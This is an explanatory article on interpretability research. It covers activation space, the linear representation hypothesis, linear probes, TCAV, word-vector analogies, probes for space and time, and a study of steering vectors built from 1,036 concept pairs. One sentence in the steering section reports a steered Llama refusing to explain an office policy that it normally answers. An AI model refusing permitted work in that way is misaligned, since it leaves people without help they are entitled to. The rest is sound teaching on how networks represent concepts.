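# Evidence that neural networks represent human-interpretable features in specific regions of activation space

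## What it means for a concept to have a place in activation space

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what any of those numbers will stand for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they stand for. Much of this research rests on the claim that, if each list is treated as a point in space, concepts that people recognise, such as the past tense, a favourable review or a curve in an image, have identifiable places in that space. Researchers disagree about what kind of place this is, and about whether the network uses the places they find to compute its output.

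### From an input to a point

A network consists of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds some constants and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The list it outputs for a given input is the layer's activation. A list of two numbers, such as (3, 1), marks a point on graph paper. Similarly, an activation of 4,000 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,000 axes, called activation space. Distances and angles there follow the same formulas as on graph paper. Such a list is also called a vector, and people often draw it as an arrow from the origin to the point.

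Most of the work on language concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. Its layers then amend these vectors. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks, known as MLPs, process each token by itself. Neither kind of block overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after $\ell$ layers a token's vector is

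$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $k$ added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

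"Neuron" has a narrower meaning than one might expect. In the standard design, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out along with the rest of the field's vocabulary, an MLP block computes

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The weights $W_1$ expand the vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and $W_2$ shrinks the result back to the width of the residual stream. The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ shift the results. Each number in the longer list is a neuron.

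A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU acts on each axis separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees to get (1.41, 0), applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream. If we rotated the whole space and the weights along with it, the model would behave as before. For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special. The architecture gives us no more reason to expect a meaning from the 3,000th number in a residual stream than from a direction that mixes all the numbers.

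### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer's activation consists of only two numbers, and the concept is "this text is in French". A researcher runs a set of French texts and a set of other texts through the network and averages the activations for each set. The French texts average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so French raises the first number by two on average and leaves the second unchanged.

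Suppose a new text has activation (2.6, 0.4). To find how far it lies along the difference vector, we first take the dot product of the two, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 5.2. Dividing by the length of the difference vector, 2, gives the projection, 2.6. The midpoint between the two means, (2, 1), has a projection of 2. The new point's projection is larger, so it falls on the French side. Its second number does not affect the result. A linear probe, a simple kind of classifier, works the same way, but it learns its direction and threshold from labelled examples instead of taking them from the means.

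Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The new point and the point (1, 0.1) both have a cosine of about 0.99 with (2, 0), but (1, 0.1) projects to 1, well on the other side of the midpoint. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a concept is present in a given input, though it is useful for comparing two directions, such as those two methods find for the same concept.

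Suppose the inputs that have a second concept cluster tightly around (2, 1), while the inputs that lack it are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 centred on that point. Both groups average (2, 1), so the difference between their averages is (0, 0) and the method returns no direction. No line can separate the groups, because any line with the whole circle on one side has the circle's centre on that side too. The concept still has a definite place, which is the disc of radius 1 around (2, 1). Inputs inside the disc have the concept, and inputs outside it do not.

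Adding a third coordinate equal to the squared distance from the centre puts the ring at height 4 and leaves the cluster near 0, so a flat sheet at height 1 separates them. A later layer could compute this coordinate from the first two. A concept that has no direction at one layer can therefore have one at the next.

Directions and regions also lead to different ways of intervening. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) model activations as a collection of clusters. They treat the centre of a cluster as an absolute location and a direction as an offset. To move an activation $h$ towards a centre $\mu$, they replace it with $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). If the centre is the French mean (3, 1), a point already there stays there for any $\alpha$. Adding the direction (2, 0) moves that point to (5, 1), an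 activation that perhaps no real French text has ever produced.

### Concepts and features

So far, "concept" has meant a property that people can name and label in inputs. A feature is a variable that the network itself represents and uses, whether or not people have a name for it. A concept need not be a feature. For example, people can label sentences by whether they contain an even number of letters, but a network may have no use for that fact. A network may also use a feature that people would struggle to identify. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a counter inside a loop, which does a definite job in a computation but would be very hard to recognise from the input or output because it matches nothing in either.

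The literature often blurs this distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the former the vehicle of a representation and the latter its content. Usage varies even when the word refers to a vehicle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits (the sub-networks behind particular behaviours) among its possible meanings.

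In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues struggled to find a satisfactory definition of a feature. They considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Smith's loop counter would not qualify, because it is not a property of the input. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This standard is demanding because prediction and causal relevance need separate evidence, and much published work gives evidence only of prediction.

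### The strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* also gave the linear representation hypothesis its current form, in which networks represent features as directions in activation space. If two features are active with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. Each additional active feature adds another term. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

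Smith noticed that the claim that networks represent features as directions can mean two things. The strong form holds that networks represent all their features this way, and the weak form that they represent some of them this way. Evidence for the weak form does little to support the strong one, because even a thousand well-documented directions would not rule out other kinds of representation. In 2024 Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Smith's essay mainly argued against a bolder view, which adds to the strong form the assumption that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. Smith later wrote that the essay's title should have called that view wrong outright.

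One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute because it makes a claim only about "some" cases, so its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of them.

How strongly the circle counts against the idea that features are directions depends on what "direction" means. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are mathematically linear, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle in a plane violates the first claim but can still satisfy the second. Olah thought mathematical linearity was the deeper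 property, and that the field would have to start over if it turned out to be false.

### Formation and use

For Lee and colleagues, the question whether the hypothesis is true has no answer as it stands, because the result changes with the details of the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" on one set of questions and under 30% on another, larger set. The choice of labels can matter as much: in a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white and almost perfectly at telling "mine" from "yours". So a claim has to name the model $M$, the location $l$ inside it, the feature $f$ and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. (Lee and colleagues use "feature" for anything in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate, so their $f$ is a concept in the sense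 given above.)

The claim also has to say which of two things it asserts. Formation means that the concept has become linearly readable in the activation. Use means that the later computation depends on that representation when it produces the output. The condition for formation is

$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\;\, y_f(x)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

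The input is $x$, and $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is model $M$'s activation for $x$ at location $l$. The weights $W$ and the constant $b$ make up a linear readout, and $\exists$ means that at least one suitable pair exists. The correct label is $y_f(x)$. The loss $\ell_f$ is the penalty when the readout misses the label, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}$ averages that penalty over the dataset, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average penalty the researcher will accept. In the French example, $W = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$ work. The new point scores 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, and a positive score means "French". If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate, and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means the readout must be at least 95% accurate.

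Whether a concept counts as linearly represented depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Suppose half the inputs in the ring example sit at the centre and half lie evenly around the ring. A line drawn just beside the central cluster classifies the whole cluster and almost half of the ring correctly, for nearly 75% accuracy, so the ring would count as a linear representation at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Similarly, if a concept occurs in 5% of inputs, a readout with $W = 0$ that always outputs "absent" meets $\varepsilon = 0.05$ while ignoring the activation. High probe accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a trivial rule on the same data.

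The condition for use presupposes formation and adds an intervention $\mathcal{I}_f$, a stated rule for altering the activation. While the model runs, the researcher makes the replacement

$$\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal{I}_f\big(\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)\big)$$

and the model uses the representation over $\mathcal{D}$ if its output then changes in the way that a change in the concept itself would have changed it. For the French detector, $\mathcal{I}_f$ might subtract (2, 0) from the activation of a French text. The test is whether the model carries on as though the text had been in another language. A change of any other kind, such as a lapse into gibberish, would not count.

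A concept can be formed without being used. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by the weights (0, 1), which keeps the second number and discards the first, and nothing else in the network receives the activation. A probe can still tell French from other languages, but subtracting (2, 0) does not change the output.

Philosophers have drawn much the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares a representation to a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets, because people use only the information about streets to navigate. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part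 in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Any statistical dependence counts as carrying information, which is a looser standard than Lee and colleagues' formation. The ring example meets it because distance from the centre shows whether the concept is present, even though no straight line separates the cases.

### The rival accounts

Researchers have defended three accounts of how concepts are located in activation space. On the directions account, each concept corresponds to a direction at any angle to the axes, and a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. On the neurons account, concepts lie along the axes that the architecture singles out, ideally with one neuron for each concept. On the regions account, concepts occupy planes, curves or clusters with their own position and shape, because a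 single direction can't capture them. Sceptics object to all three accounts that anyone who searches thousands of dimensions with labelled examples may find a place for a concept whether or not the network uses it.

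## The case for directions: evidence from labelled examples

Lee and colleagues' survey lists eleven studies with examples of concepts represented as directions and six with counterexamples. Most of the eleven relied on human-supplied labels. In this approach, a researcher chooses a concept, gathers inputs with and without it, and computes a vector that separates the two groups. If the concept is a direction, the same vector should also separate inputs that weren't used to compute it, and adding it to an activation should make the concept appear in the output. Both tests have precursors in 2013 research on word vectors.

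### Word vectors

Many language models of that period stored one fixed vector for each word, and training adjusted the vectors until they helped to predict text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relation between words had its own characteristic offset. Going from "man" to "woman" meant adding roughly the same vector as going from "king" to "queen", so that

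$$\mathrm{vec}(\text{king}) - \mathrm{vec}(\text{man}) + \mathrm{vec}(\text{woman}) \approx \mathrm{vec}(\text{queen})$$

Nobody had told the model which words were male or female. This arithmetic answered almost 40% of a set of analogy questions about grammar.

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) ran a larger test the same year in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. They wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", they subtracted the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest", added the vector for "small", and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the exact word counted as correct. Their Skip-gram model, which learns its vectors by predicting the words around each word,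 got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions right. An older recurrent network with vectors of the same length got 9% and 36%. The vocabulary held 82,000 words, so a random guess would almost never have been right.

These scores overstate how well the arithmetic works, because the search skips the three words in the question. Suppose "man" is at (10, 30), "woman" at (12, 26), "king" at (50, 30) and "queen" at (55, 20). Adding the man-to-woman offset to "king" gives (52, 26), whose cosine similarity is 0.997 with "king" and 0.993 with "queen". The nearest word is "king", and the search returns "queen" only because it skips "king". The offset points in the right direction but covers only 40% of the distance from "king" to "queen". Even an offset of zero would give the right answer if "queen" were the closest neighbour of "king".

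The result also depends on which relations the questions cover. GloVe's score fell from 75% to under 30% when researchers moved to a larger set of questions, called BATS. Results for transformers, whose vectors change with the context, are similarly mixed. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers found directions for gender, translation and the step from country to capital in the open model Llama 2, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. In two other models, researchers found a linear relation for word pairs that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive.

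### Probing layer by layer

Linear probes need only labelled inputs, rather than the word pairs an analogy test requires, so they can test for almost any concept at any layer. Studies that use probes commonly cite Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016). A probe is a separate linear readout fitted to the activations at one layer, with the network's weights left unchanged. Its accuracy on new inputs measures how well a linear readout can recover the concept from that layer. In a plain image classifier, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can't hold more information about the image than the previous layer did. If probe accuracy rises with depth, the network must have rearranged the information into a form that a flat boundary can separate, as in the ring example, where computing the distance from the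 centre made a disc-shaped region separable along a single direction.

In language models, probe accuracy often peaks well before the last layer. Lee and colleagues report that probes and interventions for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. In the eight-layer Othello network, the probe for "mine" and "yours" was almost perfect about halfway through. A probe can learn a labelling by itself, with little help from the network, so later researchers introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's score comes from this.

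### Concept vectors in image models

Been Kim and colleagues' TCAV (2018), short for "testing with concept activation vectors", took a further step, from whether a concept is readable to whether it affects a prediction. Suppose the question is whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The researcher

1. collects images of striped things and a set of random images;
2. records the activations of both sets at one layer $\ell$;
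3. trains a linear classifier to separate them and takes the vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, as the concept activation vector $v_C^\ell$;
4. measures, for each zebra photograph $x$, how fast the zebra score changes as the activation moves a tiny distance along that vector.

The last quantity is the concept sensitivity,

$$S_{C,k,\ell}(x) = \nabla h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\cdot v_C^\ell$$

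where $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_{\ell,k}$ stands for everything the later layers do to turn that activation into a score for class $k$, and $\nabla$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. If those rates are (0.5, 2) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.9, so a little more "striped" would raise the zebra score. For another photograph the rates might be (−2, 1), which gives −0.4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. To guard against flukes, the researcher repeats the procedure with many random sets and checks that the score differs from what meaningless vectors produce.

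The sensitivity measures the effect of an infinitesimal step, so a positive value doesn't mean that the network needed the stripes to recognise the zebra, or that the stripes would have been enough. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They erase concepts from the activation to find the smallest sets whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts are erased. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction.

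Larger steps along a concept direction can change how a model describes an image. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts images. Linear probes on its residual stream classified photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image networks. For each of 50 random pairs of categories, the researchers then subtracted the first category's mean activation from the second's and added the difference at every image position. At suitable strengths, this moved the model's descriptions towards the second category. For instance, adding the "pizza" direction to the activations for a photograph of hay bales on a farm produced a description of a picnic, still outdoors.

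The same experiments show that a probe can find a direction for a concept, such as "pizza", in activations that are no longer needed to describe the image. Probes worked on the image positions throughout the network. But when Rajaram and colleagues set all the image positions to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions remained about as coherent as before, because the model had already moved the information to the text positions. Steering also had less effect in the later layers.

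### Latitude, longitude and dates

A photograph either shows a pizza or doesn't. Latitude varies continuously, which makes it a harder test, since a single vector has to put thousands of places in the right order and at the right distances from each other. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 the names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, along with historical figures, creative works and newspaper headlines. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict the place's coordinates or the date of the death, release or publication:

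$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ is one name's activation, and the matching row of $Y$ holds that name's true values. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The table gives the scores on names that the probe was not trained on. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. 7B and 70B are the model sizes in billions of weights. The last column comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which predicted the same values from the spelling of the names without using a language model.

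| Dataset | Names | Linear probe, 7B | Linear probe, 70B | Nonlinear probe, 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
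| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Comparing the linear and nonlinear probes gives the best evidence here for directions in particular. The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 neurons, could have fitted coordinates that lay along a curve. Yet it was barely more accurate than the linear probe, and it was less accurate on New York City. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, which suggests that it retrieves the location even without being asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name, however, lowered accuracy.

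A probe's high score doesn't establish what the model represents. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a model with no map could pass their test. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France" and another, at right angles, for "in Peru". A probe can add 46 times the first to −9 times the second and get a reasonable latitude for any place in either country. The probe would have learned those latitudes from the labels, not from the model.

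To check this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that country's places. The error for each place is the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions give an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing, and from 0.26 to 0.43 for missing New York boroughs. For missing centuries it hardly changed, from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe tended to place an unseen country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right spot. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe would have no reason to get even the relative direction right, although it might if the model also had directions in activation space for larger areas, such as continents. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence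 that the model has coordinates of its own.

Garg asked how much of each score the names give away by themselves. A place name may contain the name of a state or borough, or a number, and some letter combinations are common only in certain countries. Garg trained predictors on counts of two to four consecutive characters and compared their $R^2$ with the probe's:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

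$U$ is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the probe captures. For world places in the 70B model, it is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77. For New York City it is 0.04, and the 7B model's probe did worse than the spelling baseline. The New York scores are no evidence for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models might be starting to form maps of individual cities. On the world, US and entertainment data, the probes clearly beat the baseline.

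Two other well-known probes hold up even better. In the Othello network, a predictor based on who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips, got 81% of squares right, while the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99%. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true from false comparisons between numbers, and these probes correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. A predictor that Garg trained on the wording of the same comparisons scored 49%. The choice of training examples mattered, though. In the 70B model, a truth probe trained only on plain statements about cities scored 37%, worse than guessing, when the statements contained the word "not". When the training statements included negated ones, the probe scored 99% on negated statements about vocabulary.

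### A thousand concept pairs

Most of these studies looked at only a handful of concepts because people had to collect the examples. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) used language models to write the examples instead, and is the largest test so far. It covers 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as compassion and cruelty, or admitting an error and hiding it. Most of the pairs relate to AI safety. Given a description of each pair in one or two sentences, two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, invented characters and situations and wrote two stories for each situation, one for each concept in the pair. With five languages, ten genres, ten situations and two models, this produced 1,000 stories per concept and 2,072,000 in total, at a cost of about $500.

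The researchers ran the stories through six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters: the base and chat versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For pair $k$ at layer $\ell$, the concept direction is the difference-in-means vector

$$v_{k,\ell} = \mu^{\text{concept}}_{k,\ell} - \mu^{\text{antagonist}}_{k,\ell}, \qquad \mu^{p}_{k,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D^p_k|}\sum_{x\in D^p_k}\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x} h_{x,t,\ell}$$

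The inner sum averages the residual stream $h_{x,t,\ell}$ over all but the first 50 tokens $t$ of one story $x$. The outer sum averages the results over the set of stories $D^p_k$ for one side $p$. This is the same calculation as in the French example, with thousands of dimensions instead of two.

The researchers tested how well each vector classifies by projecting new stories onto it and computing the AUROC, the probability that a random story about the concept scores higher than a random story about its opposite. Guessing gives 0.5. Vectors computed from only 8 stories per side had a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. But a second vector for the same pair, computed from 8 other stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47 with the first, an angle of more than 60 degrees.

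A three-dimensional example shows how two such different vectors can both work. Suppose stories about compassion lie near (1, 0, 0) and stories about cruelty near (−1, 0, 0). One small sample gives the vector (1, 1.15, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 1.15), where the 1.15 in each comes from accidents of plot and wording. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.43. The dot product with either vector is still about 1 for compassion and −1 for cruelty, because the stories are close to zero in the coordinates where the vectors differ. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such accidents can point in many directions that rarely affect the classification, so many different vectors can score well. To claim that one of them is the direction for compassion, a researcher has to show that fresh data gives the same vector.

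More data largely solved this problem within the collection. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Vectors from two halves of the full set, each with 500 stories per side, agreed at 0.994 or above. Scherbakov and colleagues then left out one language, genre or writer, built the vector from the remaining stories, and tested it on the group they had left out. They also compared it with a vector built from that group alone. The table shows the range of medians across three models.

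| Missing group | AUROC on that group | Cosine with that group's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| One of five languages | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One of ten genres | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One of two writers | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

Classification is nearly perfect in every row. In the last row, the directions computed from the two writers' stories have a cosine similarity of about 0.87, an angle of some 30 degrees, compared with 0.994 for two random halves of the stories. Each writer contributed 500 stories per side, the same number as in each random half, so sampling noise can't account for the gap. Part of the direction the method computes for compassion reflects how a particular language model writes about compassion.

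The results so far came from stories written for the purpose, so the researchers also tried the vectors on ordinary text, using 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 passages from the web. They scored each token by the cosine similarity between its activation and the concept's vector, and kept the 128 texts with the most extreme scores for each side of each pair. They then used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify whether the highest-scoring words expressed the concept in context. In every model family, all 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. Broad stylistic concepts, such as formality, had the most confirmed examples, and specialised concepts, such as memory errors in code, had the fewest.

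Between 49% and 54% of all the judged texts passed. These were the highest-scoring texts out of 128,000, so a strong reading on one of these vectors is wrong about half the time by the judge's standard. But many of the concepts are rare enough that randomly chosen texts would pass far less often. The procedure doesn't measure how many relevant texts the vectors missed.

The steering experiment tested the other prediction, that adding the vector brings out the concept. For 1,035 of the pairs, a language model wrote 24 prompts on a relevant theme that favoured neither side. While the chat models answered, the researchers changed the residual stream at every token of the reply:

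$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\bar{n}_\ell\,\frac{v_{k,\ell}}{\lVert v_{k,\ell}\rVert}$$

$\bar{n}_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. They subtracted the vector to steer towards the opposite. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the target, its relevance to the prompt and its fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which stays low if any one of them is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

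At the best layer and strength, the mean score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. An answer with one rating of 2 and two of 1 would score 1.2, so the typical effect is real but far from perfect. In one example, Llama was writing a post about whether people can improve their economic circumstances. It wrote about determination when steered towards hardiness, and about people stuck where they were born when steered towards helplessness.

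Stronger steering expressed the target concept more clearly but damaged the text more. At $\alpha = 0.5$, 47% of Qwen's answers became heavily repetitive when steered towards the second concept in a pair, compared with 2% of Gemma's. The vectors can also have unintended effects. When the researchers steered Llama towards terseness and asked it to explain an office policy, it replied tersely that it couldn't help, although the unsteered model had not refused. Steering shows that the later layers respond to a vector of this size, but other causal tests are needed to determine whether they rely on the same direction without steering.

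### What the stories build in

Stories about admitting an error and stories about hiding one differ in wording as well as concept. In the English stories, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To measure how well such cues separate the two sides, Scherbakov and colleagues repeated their method with word counts in place of activations. Counts of single words and pairs of adjacent words separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. The near-perfect scores on held-out stories are therefore much less impressive than they look, because a method that uses no language model comes close to them.

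Two findings weaken this objection. First, the vectors work on a language that was missing from the data. Word counts from English, Russian, Spanish and German can't sort stories in Mandarin, so the activations must carry something that the languages share. This could still be narrower than the named concept. If a model represents apologies in much the same way in every language, a vector that mainly detects apologies would also work in Mandarin.

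For the second, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and computed the vectors again. In eight of the ten pairs, the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one. The similarity was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a pair about utilitarian reasoning. Replacing 60 other words kept the similarity at 0.98 or above for every pair. So most of these vectors don't depend on a few telltale words, though the edited stories can still differ in hundreds of less obvious ones.

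Pairs whose two sides share most of their vocabulary are more informative. Word counts reached only 0.72 on egoism and altruism and 0.83 on truthfulness and lying, where the same words mean different things depending on what the characters are doing. The vectors for these pairs were also among those that needed the most stories to converge. Across all the pairs, the direction converged more slowly when the words on the two sides were more similar.

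The direction also depends on which texts are used for comparison. In the French example, the vector (2, 0) was the difference between the French texts and the others, so a different set of other texts would have given a different vector. Scherbakov and colleagues give the example of calm. An earlier method subtracted the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, from calm, and the result largely measured whether a text was pleasant. Comparing calm with anxiety, in stories with the same characters and events, is meant to remove that effect, but the direction then reflects the researchers' view of what the opposite of calm is.

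Even with matched opposites, the 1,036 vectors have a lot in common. The six directions that best summarise the set account for about two thirds of the squared length of the median concept vector. The largest runs from exploitation and sabotage to trust and collaboration, essentially from bad to good. It also points partly the same way as the difference between five-star and one-star product reviews, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Related concepts can have even more similar vectors, such as warmth against coldness and empathy against indifference, which have a cosine similarity of 0.94 in Qwen. These two vectors differ by more than sampling noise would produce, but text that scores high on one will almost inevitably score high on the other. The researchers therefore treat a high score as evidence for a concept, but warn that a nearby or correlated direction may be responsible for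 it.

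## Why training might produce directions, and how many can fit

Training rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the token that comes next, not for storing concepts as directions. The best-developed explanation of why directions appear anyway starts with the model's last step, which turns an activation into probabilities.

### What the output layer rewards

Let $h$ be the activation at the last token after the final layer. For every token $y$ that it can output, the model also stores a vector $\gamma(y)$, known as an unembedding. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

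$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(h\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(h\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}$$

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=h\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The choice between two words therefore depends only on $h$ and the offset between their unembeddings. Suppose the vocabulary has four words: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), and their French equivalents "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The offset from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (1, 1) for both sexes. If $h = (a, b)$, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi" are both $a$.

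Suppose a text makes a queen three times as likely as a king, whichever language comes next. The log-odds must then be log 3, about 1.1, for both pairs of words. Because the pairs share an offset, the model gets both right by setting $a$ to 1.1, and it can still use $b$ to set the odds of French. If another clue in the text doubles the odds of a queen, the model can add a vector to $h$ that raises the log-odds by log 2. Softmax therefore lets the model combine independent pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds, by adding vectors.

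Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, proved theorems that formalize this intuition. In their simplified picture of language, a text determines some hidden yes-or-no concepts, the rest are random, and the next token reveals them all. If the model has learned that the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then $h$ must have the same dot product with every male-to-female offset in all those contexts. Any difference between two offsets must therefore be orthogonal to $h$ in all those contexts. The odds are the same across contexts if the concepts are independent of one another, but in real language the odds often vary. For example, a sentence about a medieval army and one about a maternity ward can both leave gender open and still suggest different odds.

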